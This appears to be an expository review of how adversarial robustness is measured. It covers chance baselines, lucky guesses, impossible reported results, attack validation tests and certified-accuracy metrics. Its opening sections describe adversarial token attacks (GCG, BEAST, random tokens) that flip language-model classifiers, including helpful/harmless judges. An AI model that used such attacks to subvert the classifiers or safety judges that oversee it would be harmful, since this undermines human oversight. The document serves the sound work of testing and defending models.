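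Howe and colleagues used two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. They replaced each model's final layer to turn it into a classifier and trained it on 20,000 labelled examples per task. The Pythia classifiers had from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and the Qwen2.5 models had from 0.5 to 14 billion. There were six tasks, each with two classes:

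- Spam: is an email spam?
- IMDB: is a film review positive?
- Helpful: in which of two conversations is the assistant more helpful?
- Harmless: in which of two conversations is the assistant more harmless?
- PasswordMatch: do two passwords match?
- WordLength: which of two words is longer?

The Qwen2.5 models did only the first four.

All three attacks add tokens, the word fragments that a language model takes as input, to the text. RandomToken tries ten random tokens at a time, up to 1,280 times. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) starts with ten arbitrary tokens and uses gradients to find replacements that push the model towards the wrong label. BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens one token at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions at each step.

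Size alone didn't reliably make the classifiers more robust. On IMDB, GCG overturned almost all of the smallest Pythia model's correct answers but less than 20% of the largest one's. On Spam, however, the attack success rate was higher against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about a fiftieth of its size. On WordLength, size made no apparent difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not clearly on Helpful.

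Adversarial training helped much more. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 altered texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts from the pool and the original data. Attack success rates on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and more rounds brought them below 5% for models of all sizes. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach the same rate. At every size, the attack success rate rose if attacker and defender both doubled their computation, although the attacker's advantage was smaller against larger models.

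A low attack success rate after training could also mean that a model had started to give the same answer to almost every text. That is unlikely here, because accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved during adversarial training.

Using robust accuracy instead of attack success rate would not change the IMDB result. The smallest Pythia model had a clean accuracy of at least 86.1% and an attack success rate near 100%, so its robust accuracy was close to zero. The largest had a clean accuracy of at least 95.5% and an attack success rate below 20%, so its robust accuracy was at least 76%. The difference in clean accuracy is far too small to explain this gap.

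### Lucky answers among the correct ones

Helpful and Harmless were much harder than the other tasks, and no model reached 75% accuracy on either. The smallest and largest Pythia models both scored 60.9% on Helpful, where a classifier that always gives the same answer would get about 50%. With accuracy this close to chance, a robustness score based only on correct answers still includes lucky guesses.

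If the model works like the exam student, it classifies some inputs reliably and guesses on the rest. The share it classifies reliably is then its chance-corrected accuracy, (0.609 − 0.5)/0.5 ≈ 0.22. Out of 1,000 inputs, it classifies 218 reliably and guesses on the other 782, getting 391 of those right. So 391 of its 609 correct answers, or 64%, are lucky guesses.

For a clean accuracy a and a chance baseline c, the lucky share of the correct answers is

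c(1 − a) / (a(1 − c)),

which simplifies to (1 − a)/a with two balanced classes. The next table applies this formula to the lowest clean accuracies that Howe and colleagues measured for the smallest and largest model in each family. Each cell gives the clean accuracy, followed by the estimated lucky share of the correct answers.

| Task | Pythia, 7.6 million | Pythia, 11.6 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
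|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 98.0%; 2% | 99.0%; 1% | 99.5%; 0.5% | 99.5%; 0.5% |
| IMDB | 86.1%; 16% | 95.5%; 5% | 95.0%; 5% | 96.5%; 4% |
| Helpful | 60.9%; 64% | 60.9%; 64% | 67.0%; 49% | 71.0%; 41% |
| Harmless | 59.4%; 68% | 68.8%; 45% | 66.8%; 50% | 71.0%; 41% |
| PasswordMatch | 99.5%; 0.5% | 99.5%; 0.5% | – | – |
| WordLength | 87.6%; 14% | 96.0%; 4% | – | – |

Lucky answers are a bigger problem when there are few classes. In a ten-class task, only about 7% of the correct answers from a model with 60.9% accuracy would be due to luck.

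The calculation assumes balanced classes and a model that either knows an answer or guesses blindly. A model that always chose the longer conversation might score 60.9% on Helpful without guessing. The labels may also be unreliable, because they record which reply people preferred, and the two replies in some pairs are probably about equally good. The 64% is therefore a rough indication of how much of a 60.9% score could be luck, and nobody has measured it in these models.

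When a trained classifier hasn't learned the answer, its output still depends on the text, but on features that are irrelevant to the task. If that output happens to be correct, attacking it tests only its stability, meaning how easily ten extra tokens can change it. The attack doesn't test whether an adversary can disrupt something useful the model has learned.

An overall attack success rate mixes the two kinds of answer. For the Pythia models on Helpful, it is approximately

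0.36 × (success rate on known answers) + 0.64 × (success rate on lucky answers).

An overall rate of 50% could mean that the attack overturned none of the known answers and 78% of the lucky ones, or all of the known answers and 22% of the lucky ones. Readers can infer much about the known answers only when the overall rate is extreme. At 90%, for instance, the attack must have overturned at least 72% of the known answers.

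A tester could separate an attack's effect on known answers from its effect on lucky guesses by also attacking the inputs that the model gets wrong, which a score based only on correct answers leaves out. If the model either knows an answer or guesses, every wrong answer is a failed guess and should be about as easy to change as a lucky one. Suppose 64% of the correct answers are lucky guesses, and an attack changes 70% of the wrong answers and 50% of the correct ones. The success rate on known answers would then be (0.50 − 0.64 × 0.70)/0.36, or about 14%.

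Luck also affects comparisons between models. On Harmless, the estimated lucky share falls from 68% for the smallest Pythia model to 45% for the largest, so a difference in their attack success rates might come from how they guess. On Helpful, the two models have the same clean accuracy and therefore the same estimated lucky share. Attack success rates also aren't comparable across all tasks, because Howe and colleagues ran GCG for only two iterations on Helpful, Harmless and WordLength but ten on the other three, to avoid rates near 0% or 100%.

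The argument for conditional scores works well on Spam, where at most about 2% of correct answers are lucky guesses. The main comparison of attack and defence compute uses Pythia on that task. But on Helpful and Harmless, the attack success rate only partly separates robustness from ability.

### Converting conditional scores back

Converting conditional scores to robust accuracy can make them less likely to be misread. Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026) did this in *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* for seven ways of training Fuzzy ARTMAP, a classifier that learns from a single pass through the data. The classifier stores what it learns as box-shaped categories, each tied to one class.

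For each model, Cairns and colleagues attacked 1,000 pictures that the model had initially classified correctly. This kept the computation manageable for models with up to 228,000 categories and avoided counting ordinary mistakes as successful attacks. They then multiplied the resulting conditional robustness by clean accuracy to get robust accuracy. On MNIST at ε = 0.30, for example, the best method had a conditional robustness of 45.8% and a clean accuracy of 94.5%, which gives a robust accuracy of 43.3%.

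That method trains first on small perturbations and then on larger ones. When the researchers averaged over all budgets and gave the attacker full access to the model, the method ranked first on all four datasets before and after the conversion. They concluded that leaving out initially misclassified pictures did not produce the main rankings.

The conversion could hardly have changed those rankings, though. It makes two models swap places only if the one with the lower conditional score has a large enough advantage in clean accuracy, and clean accuracies within each dataset differed by about two percentage points or less. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten classes, they ranged from 80.7% to 82.9%, so the conversion could reverse the order of two models only if one's conditional score was less than 3% higher than the other's. One pair did swap places, with average scores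 of 34.8% and 34.7% before the conversion and 28.2% and 28.8% after it. If clean accuracies were 90% and 50% instead, the less accurate model would need a conditional score 1.8 times as high to tie.

Cairns and colleagues also avoided the accuracy range where conversion matters most. They left the undefended models with poor clean accuracy out of their main figure and tested all the defences at a setting that gives good accuracy.

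*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) follows PGD attacks step by step on three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST and records when each network first misclassifies a picture. This measure is conditional on the network initially classifying the picture correctly, because pictures misclassified from the start would distort the statistics. It uses 3,000 such pictures per network. The paper also calculates robust accuracy, an unconditional measure, on all 10,000 test pictures.

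Two of the networks had adversarial training, one with ε = 0.1 and one with ε = 0.2. Splitting their errors shows how they differ under an attack with ε = 0.1:

| Trained with | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust accuracy | Conditional robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 14.0% | 13.0% | 73.0% | 84.8% |
| ε = 0.2 | 15.6% | 9.2% | 75.3% | 89.1% |

The network trained with the larger budget makes slightly more mistakes without an attack, but an attack changes fewer of its correct answers to wrong ones. Its robust accuracy is 2.3 points higher, and its conditional robustness, which ignores the extra mistakes it makes without an attack, is 4.3 points higher.

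All three networks had clean accuracies between 84% and 92%, so there were plenty of correctly classified pictures to choose from. A network needs a clean accuracy of at least 30% to classify 3,000 of 10,000 pictures correctly, and one at chance would get only about 1,000 right. Durgule leaves open how step-by-step measures behave at very low clean accuracy, and warns that smooth or stable curves there may reflect a degenerate model instead of a robust one. The extreme case would be a classifier that outputs the same scores for every picture. PGD would find no gradient to follow, so the loss would stay flat and every initially correct picture would remain correctly classified through all 20 steps.

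## Chance as a ceiling when the allowed change is large

At the usual budget of 8/255, the best CIFAR-10 classifiers keep their accuracy far above the 10% chance baseline. As the budget grows, the attacker can erase more of what distinguishes one class from another, until no classifier can beat the baseline. A reported accuracy above the baseline must then come from a faulty test, so the baseline can be used to check attacks as well as classifiers.

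Carlini and colleagues include this check in their guide. They expect accuracy to fall to chance when the distortion is high. They point out that no classifier can do better than chance at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, because the attacker can turn any image solid grey.

### The grey-image proof

Colour values run from 0 to 1. Let g be the picture in which every value is 0.5.

1. Every value in every picture is at most 0.5 away from 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the attacker can therefore turn any picture into g.
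2. The classifier gives g a single label, c.
3. If a picture's true class is not c, the attacker submits g and the classifier gets it wrong.
4. Only pictures of class c can stay correct, so

robust accuracy ≤ share of class c ≤ share of the largest class.

The chance baseline is 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on MNIST, where the most common digit, 1, accounts for 1,135 of the 10,000 test pictures. If the altered picture's pixel values must be whole numbers from 0 to 255, no value is exactly halfway, so the budget has to be 128/255, or about 0.502.

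The proof holds however the classifier works. A defence that filters or rounds the picture first still gives g one label. Labelling g at random doesn't help either, because no guessing strategy has an expected accuracy above the chance baseline.

A constant classifier that always predicts the largest class reaches this ceiling exactly, so no classifier is more robust at ε = 0.5. A leaderboard at that budget would therefore favor models that ignore the image.

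The proof sets no limit on scores at the usual CIFAR-10 budget, which is about a sixteenth of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues note that noise of 0.2, well below 0.5, already makes most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable, while people can often still read an MNIST digit at 0.3. High accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 0.2 would be suspicious, but the grey-image proof doesn't rule it out.

### Pairs of inputs that conflict

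The same reasoning works for smaller budgets if two pictures are close together. Suppose the attacker can turn both a picture of a cat and a picture of a ship into the same picture z. The classifier gives z one label, so it fails on at least one of the two. With a limit of ε on the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm of the change, such a z exists whenever the pictures are at most 2ε apart in that norm, because their midpoint is within ε of both.

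Carlini and colleagues report that the median ℓ2 distance between an MNIST image and the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9. An ℓ2 budget of 4.5 is therefore enough to turn at least half of the images into a picture that could also have come from an image of a different digit.

Counting conflicts gives a limit on robust accuracy. Take 1,000 cats and 1,000 ships, and suppose that 300 cats can each be matched with a different ship that conflicts with it. Every classifier then makes at least 300 errors, so robust accuracy is at most 1,700/2,000, or 85%. If there are k pictures per class and m is the largest possible number of such matches,

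robust accuracy ≤ 1 − m/(2k).

When every cat has a match, the limit is 50%, the chance baseline for two classes.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, prove a general version for two equally common classes. Optimal transport is the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Here, moving a picture onto one that conflicts with it costs 0, and any other move costs 1. The lowest error that any classifier can achieve under attack is

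lowest error = (1 − transport cost)/2.

In the example, 700 of the 1,000 cats have no match, so the cost is 0.7 and the lowest error is 15%. Some classifier always achieves this minimum, so a tighter bound would require restricting the type of classifier.

For simple distributions, the formula shows how the limit falls to chance. Suppose each input is a single number, and the two classes follow bell curves centred on −2 and 2 with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest possible error is 2.3% without an attack and 15.9% at ε = 1. At ε = 2, the attacker can shift both curves to zero, so they coincide and the error is 50%.

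Bhagoji and colleagues also calculated the bound for real images under an ℓ2 limit, using 2,000 training images from each of two classes. Adversarially trained networks did worse than the bound allows, and the gap grew with the budget. Training stopped converging at budgets above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. But the CIFAR-10 classes were the best separated of the three pairs, and an attacker needs a much larger budget there to force accuracy down to chance. A better classifier was therefore possible at 1.5, and training failed because of the method used.

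Under an ℓ∞ limit, the pairs of classes were so well separated that the bound gave little information. The method also covers only two classes at a time. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) extends the theory with bounds based on the geometry of high-dimensional data.

A different approach estimates how much the classes overlap in the whole population of pictures. The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier can reach when some inputs could belong to more than one class. Requiring robustness in effect spreads each picture's label over every image within the budget, which increases the overlap. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, calculate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The best result they cite is 62.84%, from 2023.

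This limit is much less secure than the grey-image one because it depends on an estimate of how pictures are distributed in 3,072 dimensions. Zhang and Sun derive the limit for any classifier, with or without a certificate, but the top RobustBench entry scores 73.71% under AutoAttack at four times the budget. Both figures can be right only if AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at least 6% of the test pictures. An error in the estimated distribution seems more likely.

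### Random guessing or zero accuracy

Carlini and colleagues expect accuracy to fall to the level of random guessing at high distortion, but they also say that an attack with no limit on distortion should reduce it to 0%. These claims appear to conflict, since random guessing among ten balanced classes gives 10% accuracy.

At ε = 0.5, accuracy can be at most 10%, because the attacker can turn every picture into the same grey one. Since colour values run from 0 to 1, the attacker can submit any picture at ε = 1, and accuracy is then exactly 0%.

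An attacker who can change a picture of class y without limit succeeds if the classifier gives any picture a label other than y. A classifier that uses at least two labels must give some picture a label other than y, so the attack always succeeds and robust accuracy is 0%. This is true even of a classifier that labels one particular picture "ship" and all others "cat". A constant classifier gives every picture the same label, so no attack can lower its accuracy.

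| Budget ε | At least two labels | Always "cat", ten balanced classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clean accuracy | 10% |
| 0.5 | Between 0% and 10% | 10% |
| 1 or more | 0% | 10% |

At ε = 0.5, an ordinary network's accuracy is between 0% and 10%, depending on the attack. Replacing every picture with grey leaves accuracy at about 10%, because the network gives them all the same label. A strong attack also looks for errors on the pictures whose true class matches that label, so it should bring accuracy closer to zero.

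Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy against budget until it reaches zero. If it never does, they conclude that the tester is applying the attack incorrectly. A constant classifier is an exception, but its clean accuracy cannot exceed the share of the largest class. A deterministic model with higher clean accuracy must use at least two labels, so its curve has to reach zero.

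Accuracy is not a sensible measure of robustness when the allowed change is large, because the attacker may have turned a picture of a cat into a perfect picture of a ship, and the test still counts "ship" as an error.

### Impossible results in published papers

Some published defences have failed these checks. One is Sabre, which filters its input before passing it to an adversarially trained network. The Sabre paper was accepted at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) identified two of its results that no correct test could produce.

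Carlini gave the language model GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a screenshot of the paper, and it estimated from a figure that the accuracy at ε = 0.5 was 92.66%. His blog post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024) puts the MNIST result at over 60%. Both figures are several times the possible maximum.

The other was that accuracy rose under attack. On a set of speech commands, Sabre scored 83.57% without an attack, 91.21% under a single-step attack and 95.68% under 20-step PGD. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, and more steps should make an attack stronger.

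The Sabre team replied that the filter acts more strongly on noisier inputs and also removes noise from unaltered ones. Carlini answered that leaving the input unchanged would then be a stronger attack than the ones the team used. The team called the limit at 0.5 "theoretically sound" but said that an attack might not find the necessary changes. That explains the reported number, but it also means that the number isn't the robust accuracy. A tester also doesn't need to search for the grey image.

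The cause was an error in the evaluation code, which replaced the filter's true gradient with a poor approximation. After Carlini corrected one line, accuracy fell to 0% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The authors then added a rounding step that the paper had not described. The code for this step contained another error, and correcting it raised the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to 100%. Carlini measured this on a model he had trained with the authors' code. On MNIST, where the new step rounded every value to 0 or 1, the attack success rate was only 21%. But a 2017 paper had reported 13% for such rounding alone, so Sabre seemed to add nothing.

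The impossible scores showed only that the evaluation was wrong. Establishing that the original defence had no measurable robustness required a new test.

Carlini's post also discusses a paper from the previous year's conference, in which one figure shows an attack success rate of about 30% at a budget of 2.5. Colour values only run from 0 to 1, so an attacker with a budget of 1 can already replace any picture with any other, and the success rate should have been 100%.

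The same paper claimed that an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of a picture could not fool the classifier. Almost all MNIST digits lie entirely within that area. If two different digits have the same blank border, the attacker can turn both into the same picture, and the classifier must get at least one of them wrong.

### Planting adversarial examples to test the attack

These checks catch only gross errors. A weak attack can yield a robust accuracy of 60% at ε = 8/255, and no simple proof rules that figure out. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack by giving it a classifier known to have adversarial examples.

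Their binarization test repeats the following steps for each test picture:

1. Sample random alterations of the picture, some well within the budget and some exactly at its limit.
2. Keep the defended network up to its last layer, and replace that layer with a new one that has two outputs.
3. Train the new layer to give one label to the original picture and the mild alterations, and the other label to the alterations at the limit. Skip the picture if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
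4. Run the original attack on this modified classifier. The alterations at the limit are all valid adversarial examples, so a sufficiently strong attack should find one.

The score is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95.

A high score means little if adversarial examples are so common that random search finds them too. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also run a random attack, which tries about as many points as the real attack queries. Its success rate is the chance baseline for the attack, and it rises with the number of tries, as it does for repeated queries to a randomised classifier. If 1% of the sampled alterations change the label, 100 random tries find at least one 63% of the time, so an attack that succeeds 65% of the time on such a classifier is barely better than random search.

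The tester can make the test harder by adding mildly altered examples to the training data, which makes the new layer more robust, or easier by adding examples altered up to the limit. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack scores nearly perfectly, then comparing that score with the random attack's. For one defence, they compared three attacks that gave robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the test became harder, the two weaker attacks succeeded less often, but the strongest still succeeded every time.

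Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences. In the test of one of the remaining two, the original attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the pictures. The evaluation code had let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After they fixed this and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test with a perfect score, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defence relied on a detector of altered pictures, which the original attack did not account for. A better attack cut its robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

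Two flawed evaluations passed the binarization test. In one, the random attack succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. In the other, the attack pushed the model away from its current answer instead of away from the correct label. On pictures the model already got wrong, this sometimes corrected the mistake. The binarization test can't detect that error because its modified classifier gets every unattacked picture right. Comparing clean accuracy with accuracy under attack can reveal it, but only if the accidental corrections outnumber the new errors.

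A failed test doesn't prove that a defence is weak. Four of the improved attacks also scored below 0.95, although they had greatly reduced the measured robustness of their targets. A defence that passes may still be weak, since the attack may do worse on the original network than on the modified one. The test validates the attack and doesn't measure whether the classifier is useful. A network with good internal features but a last layer that always outputs "cat" could pass easily, because the test replaces that layer.

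### Automated checks in 2026

Newer software tries to detect failed attacks automatically. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a preprint by an independent researcher, presents an open-source tool that screens a model before running the expensive attacks. It looks for gradient masking, where a model's gradients mislead an attack without making the model robust, using three warning signs:

- The loss gradient is large on average, with a threshold of 0.1.
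- The success rates of attacks with and without full access to the model differ by more than 0.15.
- The gradient changes considerably when the tool adds a little noise to the input.

Two signs are enough to flag a model. The tool also calculates a quick score based on how far apart the classes are in the network's internal features. It then runs attacks under several kinds of limit, including ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and reports both the worst result and the average. On ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, worst-case robust accuracy averaged 23.5 percentage points lower than robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ limit alone.

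Talluri reports that the screening caught 11 of 12 setups known to mask gradients (92%). However, he tuned the thresholds on the leaderboard that supplied the test models, and he tested only on CIFAR-10. The first warning sign would also miss some known failures, such as the model that Croce and Hein described, whose gradient was almost entirely zero instead of large.

These checks don't replace a test at high distortion. The largest ℓ∞ budget in Talluri's experiments is 0.3, which is below the point where the grey image limits every classifier to chance. A constant classifier would not show any of the three signs, because its gradient is always zero and every attack on it fails equally.

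The tool's overall security score could even favour such a classifier:

score = 0.4 × accuracy + 0.4 × (1 − attack success rate) + 0.2 × certified share.

If the attack success rate counts only inputs classified correctly before the attack, the constant classifier scores 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.44 on ten balanced classes, before the certified share is added. The undefended RobustBench model, with 94.78% clean accuracy and a 100% attack success rate, scores 0.38.

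## Certified accuracy and the constant classifier

Certifying a constant classifier requires no special method because its answer never changes. On ten balanced classes, its certified accuracy is 10% at every radius, where the radius is the size of the input change that a certificate covers. Other methods certify fewer inputs as the radius grows, so their certified accuracy falls.

The chance baseline matters more for certified accuracy than for accuracy under attack, because certified accuracies are often between 10% and 40%, which is close to chance on ten classes. The comparison is also fair, since the constant classifier's score is proven too.

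### The crossing radius

The crossing radius of a method is the largest radius at which it certifies at least as many correct answers as the best constant classifier:

crossing radius = largest r with certified accuracy at r ≥ share of the largest class.

No curve can stay above the line at every budget, because the robust accuracy of any classifier that uses at least two labels falls to zero at a large enough budget.

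Beyond the crossing radius, a defender who only wants as many provably correct answers as possible is better off with the constant classifier. A method's individual certificates can still be useful there. Suppose a method certifies only 60 of 1,000 pictures at some large radius but labels all 60 correctly, so its certified accuracy is 6%. The classifier that always answers "cat" has a certified accuracy of 10%, but 900 of its 1,000 certified answers are wrong. Someone who can pass the uncertified pictures to a person would prefer the first method. If every picture needs an automatic answer, the first method's certificates at that radius are not a reason to use it.

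### Flipped training labels

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) includes the constant classifier's line in its plots. The attacker in this paper changes training labels instead of test inputs, for example by marking spam as harmless before a filter learns from it. The radius is the number of labels the attacker flips.

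The defence gives a test input the label that would win a majority vote among many classifiers, each trained after flipping each training label at random with probability q. If the vote is lopsided, a few flips by an attacker can't overturn it. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the repeated training by using a linear classifier whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels. This lets them calculate a bound on the vote, so their certificates hold with certainty, whereas certificates based on sampling hold only with high probability.

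On CIFAR-10, the defence with q = 0.12 had a certified accuracy of 50% at 175 flips and stayed above the 10% line up to its crossing radius of 427 flips, or 0.85% of the 50,000 training labels. These figures allow for an attacker who chooses a different set of flips for each test picture, which a real attacker could not do with a single training set.

A second test used pictures of dogs and fish, with 1,800 training labels and a baseline of 50%. By flipping at most 23 of those labels per test picture, an attacker could make an undefended model misclassify more than 99% of the pictures. The defence had a certified accuracy of 81.3% at 23 flips, and this fell to 50% only after more than four times as many flips, over 5% of the training set.

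Rosenfeld and colleagues call the constant classifier "not a very meaningful baseline". It is certainly not a practical alternative, but without a line showing its accuracy, a reader might take a certified accuracy of 8% at 450 flips for an achievement. They also draw the line slightly too low in one plot, at 50%. Their task there is to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and 1,135 of the 2,163 test pictures are 1s, so the best constant classifier scores 52.5%.

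In this setting the defender must choose the constant label without using the training labels. A classifier that always predicts the most common training label is not constant, because the attacker can change which label is most common. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each class, so the attacker can do this by flipping one label.

### Changed pixels

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) measures robustness by the number of pixels an attacker can change, by any amount, in the test image, the training images or both. The method divides the pixels among T small networks, each of which sees only its own share, so a changed pixel can affect at most one vote. Each changed vote narrows the winning class's lead by at most two, so the number of changed pixels the certificate covers is half the lead, rounded down.

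On MNIST, a classifier that always answers "1" is right on 11.35% of the test images, however many pixels change. The table compares this figure with the certified accuracy of three versions of the defence that use a simple vote.

| Networks | Clean accuracy | Above 11.35% at | Below 11.35% at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 95.8% | 12 pixels (20.1%) | 13 pixels (0%) |
| 60 | 83.5% | 20 pixels (16.1%) | 25 pixels (6.3%) |
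| 80 | 71.3% | 24 pixels (13.2%) | 32 pixels (5.3%) |

With 25 networks, the winning class can lead by at most 25 votes, so no certificate covers more than 12 pixels. Adding networks increases the radius at which certified accuracy drops below the constant classifier's accuracy, but each network then receives fewer pixels and clean accuracy falls. On CIFAR-10, a version with 115 networks certified 18.9% of pictures at 40 pixels and 8.9% at 50, so it drops below the constant classifier's 10% somewhere between those radii.

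These versions give each network pixels at regular intervals across the picture. When Hammoudeh and Lowd assigned pixels to 25 networks at random instead, certified accuracy at 12 pixels was 11.3%, no better than always answering "1".

Competing methods can also have lower certified accuracy than a constant classifier. One defence against attacks on a connected patch of a CIFAR-10 picture had a certified accuracy of 72.7% for the most favourable 24-pixel shape and 0% for the least favourable, while a constant classifier gets 10% for every shape.

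Hammoudeh and Lowd summarise each method by its median certified radius, counting the radius of a misclassified input as minus infinity. On ten balanced classes, the constant classifier gets more than half of the inputs wrong, so its median is minus infinity. If more than half of the test set belonged to the class it predicts, its median would be plus infinity.

### Average certified radius

Work on randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an input, often uses the mean instead. Average certified radius counts misclassified inputs as zero and gives a correctly classified input the radius

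R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the probability that the network gives the winning label to a noisy copy of the input. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so R is zero at p = 0.5 and 1.28σ at p = 0.9. The average certified radius equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, and this area is infinite for a constant classifier.

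In practice the score is finite because testers have to estimate p. They classify N noisy copies of each input and use a lower bound on p that holds with confidence 1 − α. If all N copies get the same label, the bound is α^(1/N). With the usual N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, no radius can exceed about 3.8σ.

In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues prove that a constant classifier can nevertheless score as high as one likes. With K classes, the largest class makes up at least 1/K of the test set, so

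average certified radius ≥ (σ/K) × Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and the right-hand side grows without limit.

The constant classifier's score grows very slowly with N, though. On ten balanced classes with the usual N, it is about 0.38σ. At σ = 1, Sun and colleagues list a score of 0.534 for a network trained in the simplest way, on pictures with random noise. The constant classifier would need about 150 million noisy copies per picture to match that.

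Raising σ inflates the score with much less computation. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that, for a useful classifier, extra noise first increases the certified radii and then wipes out narrow decision regions, which lowers the average radius again. The constant classifier has no such regions to lose. At σ = 2.5, it would score 0.95 with the usual N, more than any CIFAR-10 model that Sun and colleagues list. Comparing models only at the same σ, as they do in their tables, prevents this inflation.

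With two classes, the constant classifier can win without any tricks. Sun and colleagues compare it with a classifier that is right on every input with p = 0.9, at σ = 1:

| Noisy copies N | Constant classifier | p = 0.9 on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers changes twice as the number of copies grows, and above 200 copies the constant classifier always ranks first. At N = 100,000 its average certified radius is 1.9, while that of the other, useful classifier can't exceed 1.28. Yet the useful classifier certifies every input up to a radius of nearly 1.28, and the constant classifier certifies only half of them correctly. The constant classifier has the higher average because it still certifies inputs at radii where the useful classifier certifies none.

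The more practical objection is that the average gives more weight to inputs that are already easy. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ, about as much as raising p from 0 to 0.76, while raising it from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing. Sun and colleagues found that specialised training methods did better than simple noise training on easy CIFAR-10 pictures and worse on hard ones.

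To test whether this bias could explain the reported progress, they started from simple noise training and deliberately made it neglect hard pictures. After a warm-up, they discarded training pictures with a low p, which made up 42% of the data at σ = 1. They then showed the network the pictures with long radii more often, and searched for noise that would still fool it on easy pictures. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1. CAT-RS is the specialised method with the best previous average, and the first row is calculated.

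| Method | Average radius | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.75 | Radius 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "cat" | 0.38 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Simple noise training | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 9.2% | 2.3% |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 22.0% | 14.2% |
| Neglecting hard pictures | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 23.1% | 16.1% |

The new method, which neglects hard pictures during training, had the highest average, but at radius 0 it correctly classified 9.5 percentage points fewer pictures than simple noise training. Its lead over CAT-RS is clear only at σ = 1. At σ = 0.25, the reported scores were 0.564 for the new method and 0.562 for CAT-RS, but three repeated runs of the new method averaged 0.561. On ImageNet, the new method achieved 85% to 97% of the best method's gain over simple noise training.

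The specialised methods still made progress at large radii. Simple noise training falls below the 10% line between radii of 1.5 and 1.75, while the other two methods are above it at 2.5. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this progress but object that a single average hides what the methods give up to achieve it. Of the ten papers they reviewed that customised a model and claimed a new best result, seven based the claim on the average alone.

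They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, choosing the noise level separately for each. If N or α differs between studies, they suggest publishing the whole distribution of p, measured with a large N. Readers can then calculate certified accuracy for another N without rerunning the model. For their own model at σ = 1 and radius 0.5, cutting N to 100 and raising α to 0.01 would lower certified accuracy from 36.5% to 31.6%. One model is better than another regardless of N only if, for every threshold between 0.5 and 1, a larger share of its inputs has a p above that threshold.

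For this to work, p must be the probability of the correct label. Sun and colleagues' formal definition uses the most likely label instead, so a constant classifier would get p = 1 on every input. With the correct label, it gets p = 1 on 10% of the inputs and p = 0 on the rest, which gives the same flat line.

### Certificates beside attack success rates

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applies smoothing to language models that read a description of network traffic and name the type of attack, if any. It adds noise only to features that an attacker controls directly, such as port numbers and packet sizes. The test sets had 40 samples per class, so the constant classifier's accuracy is 25% on CIC-IDS-2018, which has four classes, and 33.3% on HIKARI-2021, which has three.

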